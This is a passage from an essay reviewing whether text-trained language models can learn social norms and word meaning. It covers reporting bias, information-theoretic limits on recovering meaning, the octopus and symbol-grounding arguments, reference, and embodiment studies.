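When writers don't mention normal behaviour, they mainly leave out what people do. Reading in class may be an example. Americans find it very appropriate, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it inappropriate. Writers have little reason to report that a pupil read in class, unless she was secretly reading a novel. If this omission misled the two models, it didn't mislead GPT-5.

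People write disproportionately about violations, which makes bad behaviour look common but can also show what people disapprove of. Counting how often "was late" and "was on time" appear would suggest that people are nearly always late. But the sentences about lateness mention apologies, excuses and annoyed hosts, which show that people think one should be on time. A corpus full of complaints may therefore be more useful than an accurate record of behaviour for appropriateness ratings, which concern approval.

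Fiction is a different problem, because the reactions may be as unrealistic as the events. When a newspaper reports that someone interrupted a wedding, the event is unusual but the guests' dismay is real, whereas in a romantic comedy the guests may applaud. Strimling and colleagues suspected that something like this led models to rate kissing at the movies too generously. Stories can also distort a model's expectations about ordinary events. When Shwartz and Choi asked GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on a tap, one of its answers was that his blood sprayed everywhere. A model can learn to tell a horror story from a plumbing manual by its style, but a single sentence about a tap contains few clues to its genre.

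### What one utterance leaves open

People also leave things out because the listener knows the situation. Garfinkel asked students to write down ordinary conversations in two columns, with the words on the left and what the speakers meant on the right. In one conversation, a man told his wife that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. The right-hand column was much longer, and included the facts that Dana was their four-year-old son, that his father was driving him home from nursery school, and that he had always needed lifting to reach the slot before.

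Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on how well anyone can recover a speaker's meaning without such knowledge. Let M be the meaning the speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance then has two parts:

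H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows both the utterance and the context. I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that the utterance leaves and the context resolves.

Suppose a dinner guest says, "It's getting late." She might want to leave, want another guest to leave, want the host to serve the food, or just be remarking on the time. Suppose the words alone leave one bit of uncertainty about which she means. How often can a listener who has only the words guess her meaning correctly?

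The limit comes from a standard result called Fano's inequality. Imagine that the listener guesses and then finds out the truth in two steps. He first learns whether his guess was right. If his probability of error is e, this resolves H₂(e) bits on average, where H₂ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. If he was wrong, he still has to learn which of the other three meanings was correct, which takes at most log₂(3), or 1.58, bits. The two steps together must cover the whole uncertainty, so

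H₂(e) + e × log₂(3) ≥ 1

The smallest e that satisfies this is about 0.19, for which the two terms are 0.70 and 0.30, so his accuracy cannot exceed about 81%. He reaches this limit if one meaning has a probability of 81% and the other three have about 6% each. With the same bit of uncertainty, he is right only half the time if the words leave two equally likely meanings. A host who sees the guest putting on her coat can tell which meaning she intends.

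When a language model has only an utterance to interpret, nothing it computes can contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the utterance itself does. Training can't raise this limit, even for a perfect learner with unlimited text or a model that has also learned from images or human feedback.

### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell illustrated the limit with Mandarin, whose speakers can drop a pronoun when the listener can infer it. For example, "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" They took 904,996 short lines from a collection of Chinese television subtitles. Each line had exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped, and speakers dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. They trained small decoders to identify the correct pronoun, out of 12, from the internal states of six models, three of which had also learned from images.

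A baseline that copies the pronoun if the line has one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time, and no model did considerably better. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. These figures make the task look easier than it is, because almost 80% of the lines contain the pronoun. By a rough calculation, the baseline recovers only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, and even a perfect decoder could recover about two thirds.

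The colour test used records of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip, in words such as "darkish red", and the listener has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and trained decoders to estimate the target's colour from the description alone. An estimate counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target in a colour space whose three coordinates each run from 0 to 1. Every model scored below the calculated ceiling of 70%.

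The ceiling follows from a proof, so it is unsurprising that the models stayed under it. The tests are more useful for showing how much a line or a description leaves out. The colour ceiling is less certain than the Mandarin one because Cheng and Cotterell estimated the remaining uncertainty with a trained classifier, and a better classifier might find less of it. The listeners also had an easier task than the decoders, since they only had to choose among three chips, not know the exact shade.

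### From one speaker to a whole group

The limit concerns what one speaker means by one utterance. It doesn't imply that models trained on text must have a poor grasp of social life, for two reasons.

Cheng and Cotterell's context, C, includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical surroundings, so some of what their decoders lacked was itself text. The line before a dropped pronoun often makes clear who is meant. A novelist who writes "It's getting late" may add that the guest was reaching for her coat. Language models read long passages, and the survey questions in the previous section included the situation as well as the behaviour. Cheng and Cotterell analysed only single turns and left richer contexts to later work.

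A norm is also a fact about a group, and many texts bear on it. Suppose that each remark about using a phone at dinner supports the right conclusion only 60% of the time. The majority of 101 independent remarks would still be right about 98% of the time. So a learner can be unsure what each speaker meant and still become confident about what people in general accept.

Reporting bias is a more serious problem here than ambiguity because what different writers say is not independent. If all writers leave out the same thing for the same reason, a million texts may be no better than a hundred. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that, at worst, reporting bias could limit how much human knowledge can be learned from text.

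We can adapt the inequality to norms by replacing the speaker's meaning with the norm and the utterance with the entire corpus. It still holds, but it doesn't show the crucial quantity, which is how much uncertainty about the norm the corpus leaves. For everyday American norms, the models' accuracy suggests that text and post-training together leave little uncertainty, even for scenes that people rarely write about. A norm can therefore be learnable even if nobody states it. The models' weak grasp of cultural differences might mean that text leaves much more uncertainty about those differences, or that the prompts failed to draw out what the models had learned. Eriksson and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

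### Complaint, gossip and advice

People do put many norms into words. Parents tell children not to stare, and novelists depict such scenes. Guides for immigrants explain how early to arrive for dinner. On internet forums, people describe family quarrels and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Gossip is mostly spoken, but the gossip that reaches text is especially informative because it records what third parties thought of the behaviour.

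Gordon and Van Durme also list kinds of sentence that reveal what their writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Sentences can reveal norms in the same way. The complaint "He was an hour late and didn't even apologise" conveys that people who are late should apologise.

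Using such clues requires handling negation well, which early models could not do. Shwartz and Choi tested models on choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event. Adding sentences of the "but it didn't" type usually made the results worse. One model treated as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had connected onions with tears but failed to account for the lack of onions. Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the failure is weak evidence about current ones.

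Explicit writing about norms is also slanted. Etiquette books concentrate on occasions that make readers nervous, and often describe how the writer wishes people behaved. Complaints describe misbehaviour, and people rarely write to report that a stranger behaved acceptably. A learner that relied on such sources could become too strict. All four models in the study of 90 societies rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, though post-training could also explain this.

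A model trained on text is therefore most likely to miss norms that people hardly ever break, don't need to teach, and share so widely that outsiders don't find them strange. Even these may follow from norms that people do write about. The rule about the empty bus, for instance, resembles many others about keeping one's distance from strangers. Researchers could test whether models miss unwritten norms by taking an open model with a public corpus, counting how often the corpus mentions each scene in a survey, and checking whether the model makes larger errors on the scenes mentioned least.

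## Whether words without reference can have meaning

A model might learn enough from text to predict how people will judge a scene, and so correctly describe shouting in church as inappropriate. Its word "church" might still not refer to churches. Sceptics think that a language model only puts words where people would put them, and that its readers supply all the meaning.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

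In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for handling Chinese characters by their shapes alone. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

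In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could have a meaning that doesn't depend on somebody else interpreting it. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters, finds others, and looks those up too, without ever learning what any of them mean.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. Searle doubted that any kind of AI could understand. Harnad asked only how symbols inside a system could be meaningful, whether or not the system understood them, and he thought the question could be answered. He proposed linking some symbols to sensory representations that let the system recognise things. Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and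 Millière think they face the same problem, because a vector learned from text seems to record only how a word relates to other words.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It manages small talk, but when one of the castaways asks how to build a coconut catapult, Bender and Koller expect it to fail, because it doesn't know what a coconut is.

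They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to get across. Intents usually concern things outside language, since someone who asks for the salt wants salt. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A model trained only on text observes expressions, and never the intents or the things.
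3. Nobody can work out from the expressions alone what they are related to.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Premise 3 resembles the observation that nobody can work out telephone numbers from a list of names. But what people write depends heavily on what they mean, whereas their names have no bearing on their telephone numbers. Most of the replies rely on this difference.

The prediction about the catapult now looks doubtful. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they assume in their own version that the castaways might never notice the switch. This doesn't refute the argument, because an octopus that answered perfectly might still mean nothing by its answers. But errors then no longer support the argument. If a model can be fluent about coconuts without meaning anything, neither GPT-4.5's mistake about reading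 in church nor its accuracy elsewhere shows whether it meant anything by its answers.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, list the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus among those who suspect that models only imitate meaningful language. In *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024), Titus argues against inferring understanding from output that looks meaningful. Developers train models to reproduce statistical patterns in what people write, and people mostly write things that make sense, so the output would look meaningful whether or not anything in the model was sensitive to meaning.

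If word statistics can explain a model's good answers, including accurate appropriateness ratings, those answers are weaker evidence that it understands social norms. This doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because an explanation in terms of word statistics can be true alongside one in terms of meaning, just as an account of someone's neurons can be true alongside an account of what she meant. Deciding whether both explanations are true of a model requires a view of what meaning is.

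### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject premise 1. They think Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on a connection to objects, and they give many examples of terms whose meaning doesn't seem to depend on one. "Justice" and "wit" have no discernible referent. An "aphid-sized accordion" doesn't exist, and a "perpetual motion machine" can't, but people understand both phrases. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing they named the same thing.

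Even for "postage stamp", it is hard to list every possible referent. Stamps could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones. People recognise each of these as a stamp without having considered them all in advance, because a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

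On this view, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people can say little about what these terms ultimately refer to, but the equation still means something to them. A language model that assigns a high probability to the statement that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has already acquired part of the role of "stamp".

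Piantadosi and Hill also answer premise 3 by arguing that text holds clues to human concepts because those concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements hold clues to gravity. How much a learner can recover is an empirical matter, and a colour experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe suggests that it can be a lot. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had already learned how colours relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match them to the codes.

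They don't claim that the octopus could find a coconut. It lacks part of the role of the word "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. But people who didn't know that water was H₂O also lacked part of the role of "water", and the word still meant something to them.

The reply only partly addresses Bender and Koller's argument, because they define meaning through intents, and people can intend to say something about justice whether or not justice is an object. Piantadosi and Hill's discussion of intent is therefore more important, though more speculative. They argue that if a model's internal states have conceptual roles, its sentences express those roles and so have intent in one sense. In another sense, intent requires a goal that the speaker plans to achieve, and they think large models probably plan implicitly to some extent.

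Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a different objection. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something else has to pick out the one that fits the actual world. The months of the year, discussed earlier, are a small example, because their co-occurrence counts fit a circle running forwards or backwards equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow exceptions for words like "and", which doesn't name anything. A model that has learned which inferences "and" permits may have learned its whole meaning.

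Much of the meaning of "rude" seems to be its role in how people judge and respond to acts. A rude act calls for an apology, ignorance can excuse it, and the victim may complain but usually shouldn't respond with violence. A learner can find all of this in text. But "rude" also applies to some acts and not to others, so it lies somewhere between "and", which doesn't apply to anything, and "coconut", which refers to a kind of object.

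### Inheriting reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the stronger possibility that a model's words do refer. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it, but the ants have said nothing.

Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. His only substantial belief about Peano comes from the one sentence he has read about him, and it is false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke still refers to Peano. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, he does so because he picked up the name from people who got it from others, in a chain of use that goes back to Peano himself. This is a form of externalism, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

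Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. People also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

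Mandelkern and Linzen infer that premise 2 describes text misleadingly. The words in a corpus have histories that connect them to Peano, elms and water, even if the model has no access to the connection. This suggests that a speaker's words can refer to things without the speaker having learned the relation between words and things. It doesn't refute the conclusion that a model can't learn that relation.

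Whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the language community. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards thinking that it does, without claiming to have proved it. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, models should be able to do this. If it requires an intention to use words as others do, it is harder to show that models qualify. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that children refer successfully without any clear idea of a language community, so any such intention must be undemanding.

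*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a stricter requirement: the speaker must have intentions, because the same words can express different things on different occasions and only the speaker's intention settles which. It argues that models lack the necessary attitudes, so their words have no meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen's final example suggests otherwise. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. After learning to use it, he writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he means it. But Izzy has a body and presumably wants to get out, so the example may be convincing because of features that a language model lacks.

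Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, call their reply an internalist rejoinder. Internalists think meaning depends mainly on what is in a speaker's mind. Baggio and Murphy accept that the argument works for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against generalising from these expressions to reference as a whole.

Their warning matters for norm words. A chain of use can lead from a name back to its bearer, or from "water" back to a liquid, but nobody ever pointed at rudeness and named it. Putnam's point about experts applies better here, since a newcomer who calls something rude means what the locals mean by the word, even if she is wrong about where they draw the line. But the experts on rudeness are ordinary members of the community, and communities disagree about what is rude. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote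 that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. This hardly matters for "elm", but if a model outputs "Arriving an hour late is rude" without specifying a place, there may be no fact about which community's standard "rude" refers to.

### How training could connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states as well as in the history of its words. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: connecting a representation to things in the world, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what a conversation partner has in mind, and to entries in a database. They argue that only the first solves Harnad's problem, because the others tie one representation to another.

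This counts against Harnad's own solution too. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a neural network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would have access only to recordings, just as a language model has access only to text.

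The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state inside a system to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, partly because smoke can't be mistaken. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and evolution favoured them because they do. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

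Text can meet the condition about information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard about it from others, who learned of it in turn. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain. A weakness of the comparison is that someone who reads about uranium already knows from experience what metal is like and what it is for something to be heavy or dangerous, while a model trained only on text has learned every word from text.

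Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on post-training to meet the condition about selection. When raters reward factual accuracy, training preserves internal states that help the model produce true statements. Those states acquire the function of tracking facts, and can fail at it. On this reply, premise 2 does not describe finished chatbots, because they have learned from more than text. Cheng and Cotterell similarly observe that human feedback adds information about successful communication that a raw corpus lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, because tracking it helps them predict the next move.

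One possible objection is that the model's link to the world depends entirely on the people who rate it. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake about uranium, training favours answers that repeat it.

The objection has less force for norm words. Raters can all be wrong about uranium, but if everyone in a community finds a remark rude, they can hardly be wrong. When a rater marks down a curt answer, that reaction is part of what makes such answers rude. The link is therefore more direct than for uranium. It is also narrow, because the raters are a small sample of people from particular places, and they mostly judge how a chatbot talks, which reveals little about the norms for physical behaviour in public.

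Even a model that met both conditions might not represent rudeness as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have "alien" contents, shaped by what mattered in their training. A state that looks like a representation of rudeness might track whatever raters tend to penalise, including blunt but useful criticism. They also stress that having content doesn't amount to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves in that case. Grounding would at least make the model's statements about church true or false of churches, which is necessary for being right about them.

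### What true statements can teach

Premise 3 is the easiest to test with mathematics. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could learn from assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value. Programmers write many of them to check their code, and English has them too, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Because people usually try to say what is true, assertions are indirect evidence of what expressions stand for.

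Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner an unrealistic advantage. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the correct answer. It must then represent each expression so that anyone comparing two representations can tell, without further questions, whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating meaning. It requires less than knowing what the expressions refer to. They agree that a system without grounding cannot know this if meaning is a matter of identifying real objects.

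Emulation is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, "2+6" is 8 in every sum. To label "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does. If that string is "8", the label is the position of "8" in the list, and "4+4" gets the same label. The search always ends because every expression equals itself. Two expressions then have the same value exactly when their labels match.

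Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of simple programming languages, each with its own secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number *n* and checks whether *n* is less than *m*. The learner must determine when this check has the same value as "true".

Suppose the learner has tried values of *n* up to 1,000,000, and the check came out true every time. The secret number might be infinite, in which case the check is always true. It might also be 1,000,001, in which case the check fails at that value. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it must produce the same representations, and these will be wrong for one of the two languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the secret number could still be larger than any value the learner has tried.

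This limit is real, but it is less damaging to language models than it sounds. The learner must be right in infinitely many contexts without ever making a mistake. If *n* could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would reveal all that matters about *m*, because each could halve the remaining range. The learner can already find out whether any particular check is true, and someone who watched the programs run could see no more than that after finitely many runs. The difficulty therefore doesn't come specifically from a lack of contact with the world. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

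Experiments suggest that transparency matters. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), language models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language could reliably evaluate and compare them. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers changed only the language's transparency.

Talk about norms is far from transparent. A lodger who asks before taking food from the refrigerator is being polite, but Garfinkel's students discovered that a son who asks can give offence. A learner therefore can't give "asking first" the same value everywhere. But writers often mention who is asking whom, and a model that reads whole passages can use this information. The theorem would become relevant if the correct judgement depended on something like *m* that no finite amount of text revealed. This might be true of local standards in places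 that people seldom write about.

### Why rudeness is easier than a coconut, and where it isn't

Reference seems less important for norm words such as "rude" than for "coconut". Coconuts would be the same if nobody talked about them, and text contains only descriptions of them. What is rude in a community depends partly on what its members complain about, apologise for and warn their children against. People do much of this in words, so a corpus can contain the actual complaints, apologies and warnings as well as descriptions of them.

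Text contains some rude acts as well as descriptions of them. An insulting comment on a website is itself rude, and the angry replies below it are real reactions. Amin and colleagues asked people to judge the toxicity of comments like these. A model trained on text alone has therefore encountered many insults directly, which it can't do with physical objects such as coconuts.

People don't need identical concepts to share a word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom presumably had no idea that they differed. If a common practice lets people share the word "penguin" despite these differences, it can probably do the same for "appropriate", even though people can't settle disputes about that word by pointing to an object.

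The octopus argument becomes convincing again when someone has to recognise an actual scene as rude. Two villages could have identical books about manners, which call it rude to stand too close to a stranger. People might feel crowded at half a metre in one village and at a metre in the other, but learn this by standing near others and never write it down. As in the Twin Earth thought experiment, the word "rude" would then be used the same way in both sets of books but apply to different acts. A learner with only the books could explain the rule perfectly and still stand at the wrong distance.

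The studies of appropriateness ratings avoided this difficulty because they described the scenes in words. Someone who describes a man as "staring" or "shouting" has already decided that he looked for too long or spoke too loudly. At a real funeral, an observer first has to tell whether the sound from the back row is a laugh or a sob. Describing scenes with neutral measurements, such as how many seconds a look lasted, would test more of this ability than using words like "staring".

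In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose checking separately whether a system's words pick out the right objects, support the right inferences and fit social practice. A system can pass one check and fail another. For social meaning, they suggest measuring an error by how much effort it is expected to take to repair the misunderstanding, though they admit that measurement here is less settled.

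Deferring to experts doesn't close this gap. A person who can't recognise an elm can wait for a botanist, since little depends on the answer, but someone who can't tell that she is standing too close to another person has to decide whether to step back before she can ask.

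## What bodily and social experience adds

A language model has no experience of physical social situations, such as standing too close to someone. How much this limits its understanding of social norms depends on how far concepts rely on the body, and on whether reading can replace living among people.

### Strong and moderate embodiment

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in *Grounded Cognition* (2008) that people think partly by simulation, re-creating perceptions, movements and feelings from past experience. Thinking about a flower partly reactivates what it was like to see and smell one. According to strong embodiment theories, a concept consists of such simulations or can't exist without them. According to moderate theories, simulation matters, but language can partly substitute for it because people describe what they see, do and feel. Barsalou's own position leaves some room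 for this, since he thinks people can do undemanding tasks using associations between words.

In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson set out to show that word statistics miss something people know from having bodies. Participants read about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. Few people have read about either, but the participants rated the leaves as far more sensible. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses word counts, found both endings about equally related to the rest of the story. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people work out what a body could do with the objects, which word associations don't reveal.

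LSA ignores word order, so its failure is weak evidence about later models. Jones and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Its outputs did favor the workable objects, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect in people.

Judging an unfamiliar scene often takes the same kind of inference. Someone judging whether it is appropriate to do a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator has to realise that there is no table, the ride is short, and the pieces will be in everyone's way.

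If the strong theories are right, a person who judges that a stranger is too close partly re-creates the feeling of being crowded. A model trained on text can't do that, so it should misjudge physical behaviour wherever it has no human judgment to copy. If the moderate theories are right, the model should judge norms well where people describe their experience, and badly where they can't or don't bother to.

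So far, the results on written scenes fit the moderate theories better. GPT-4.5 came close to the American consensus, even though people hardly ever write about many of the scenes. GPT-5 predicted cultural differences in kissing much better than differences in talking. If a lack of bodily experience were the main obstacle, kissing should have been among the hardest behaviors to predict. But a defender of strong embodiment can reply that these models predict people's judgments without having the concepts, and no rating task could rule that out.

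### Which features of concepts models recover

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 words, which people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered movements of body parts, such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 had also learned from images. The models kept answering that they had no body when asked how they experienced each word, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it.

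GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. Because people disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model's match was worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 scales | 9 of 21 comparisons |
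| Sensory | 4 of 6 scales | 0 of 18 comparisons |
| Motor | 2 of 5 scales | 0 of 15 comparisons |

The decline from non-sensorimotor to motor features appears in both columns, but GPT-4 did so much better than the other models that the gap can't be a fixed limit on what models learn. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap further.

Training on images might explain GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, which tended to be largest on the scales most closely tied to sight, such as how easily a word evokes a mental image. How closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from images also spread to related features, such as touch.

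However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. A model therefore doesn't seem to need images to reach that level, even if they helped GPT-4.

Motor features may be hardest for models either because people seldom describe their movements or because understanding these features takes a body. The first explanation is a form of reporting bias and fits moderate embodiment, while the second fits strong embodiment. The study can't show which is right. It also tested a rather odd skill, since a model might correctly describe how people pick flowers and still fail to predict how strongly they would say they experience a flower with their torso.

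Xu and colleagues didn't examine norm concepts separately. Words of judgement such as "rude" and "appropriate" probably belong near the non-sensorimotor end, since they mainly convey approval or disapproval, and rudeness has no typical look, smell or movement. GPT-4 did very well on pleasantness, the nearest equivalent to approval. But the behaviours that people judge are often sensory or motor, such as belching, shoving or shouting. GPT-4 was weakest on hearing, which norms about noise depend on.

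### What people born blind know

People blind from birth provide a human comparison, because much of what they know about how things look must come from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 of them, along with two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

This is puzzling if blind people simply remember descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. They can infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, and that it is shaped rather like a bird because it flies. This reasoning helps little with colour, which often differs between related animals.

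Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) replied that language can supply knowledge of how animals look without explicit descriptions. They showed that similarities between animals' word embeddings partly match the way people group the animals by appearance. Two animals can have similar embeddings because they turn up in similar stories and habitats, even if nobody mentions their skin. Kim and colleagues answered that learning about appearance this way still depends on inference, for word statistics as well as for people. The two positions are close, since both imply that language carries far more information about appearance than anyone states.

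Reporting bias makes the result for colour less surprising, since sighted people may rarely mention an animal's colour in conversation even when they could easily name it if asked.

Xie and Alanwar compare text-trained models to people born blind. They think text contains the relations among concepts, while the senses supply the content. The comparison is limited because blind people can touch a cat, hear it and feel its weight. Blind people show that language can largely make up for one missing sense, but not that it could make up for all of them.

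A woman born blind can know that guests shouldn't wear white to an American wedding, and can disapprove of a guest who does, but she needs another person to tell her what colour the guest's dress is.

### Learning by talking to insiders

Blind people also spend their lives talking with sighted people, and the sociologist Harry Collins thinks this kind of contact matters more than having a particular body. He calls the result interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to do it. Collins himself is the best-known example. He did no physics himself but had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In an experiment published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought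 Collins was the physicist.

Collins and his colleagues also ran imitation games, in which a judge questions two people in writing, one of whom is pretending to belong to the judge's group. Colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision usually escaped detection. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. Collins attributes the difference to social contact, since colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while most people with normal vision have hardly ever heard colour-blind people discuss what they see.

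These results count against strong embodiment, at least for fluency. Collins holds that a community's language depends on the bodies its members have, but that an individual needs only enough of a body to join in the talk. He denies that reading is enough, so on his view a language model doesn't gain this fluency merely by taking in more talk than anyone alive. Readers can't tell from books and journals alone which claims insiders take seriously. In 1996, for instance, the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming to have found evidence of gravitational waves, and specialists ignored it. An outsider could have read it in the journal without realising that specialists didn't believe it.

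Collins later argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that no computer would become fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent without being embedded in this way, so his prediction now looks wrong, unless fluency means passing a much more demanding test than ordinary conversation.

His reason for the prediction has held up better, and it applies well to norms. A newcomer may read in an etiquette book that guests should send a handwritten note after dinner, and learn only from the neighbours that nobody has done so for years. The models estimated poorly how norms had changed over two decades, roughly as Collins would expect of a reader who has never talked to the locals. But the contrast between reading and talking is less sharp for models than for his imagined outsider, because their training data includes many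 forum discussions in which people mock outdated advice, and raters correct their answers in post-training. They still lack correction from the community whose norms they describe.

### When the norm has to be seen

A robot in a kitchen has to work from what it perceives, not from a written description. It may misperceive what is happening, perceive it correctly but overlook the detail that matters, or not know the norm. All three kinds of failure have appeared in recent tests with pictures and videos.

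A study from Johns Hopkins University shows that perception is a clear problem for models. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of people doing things, often together. Participants had rated how far apart the people were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating or acting jointly, and how pleasant the scene was. The researchers then tried to predict these ratings from the internal states of more than 350 models.

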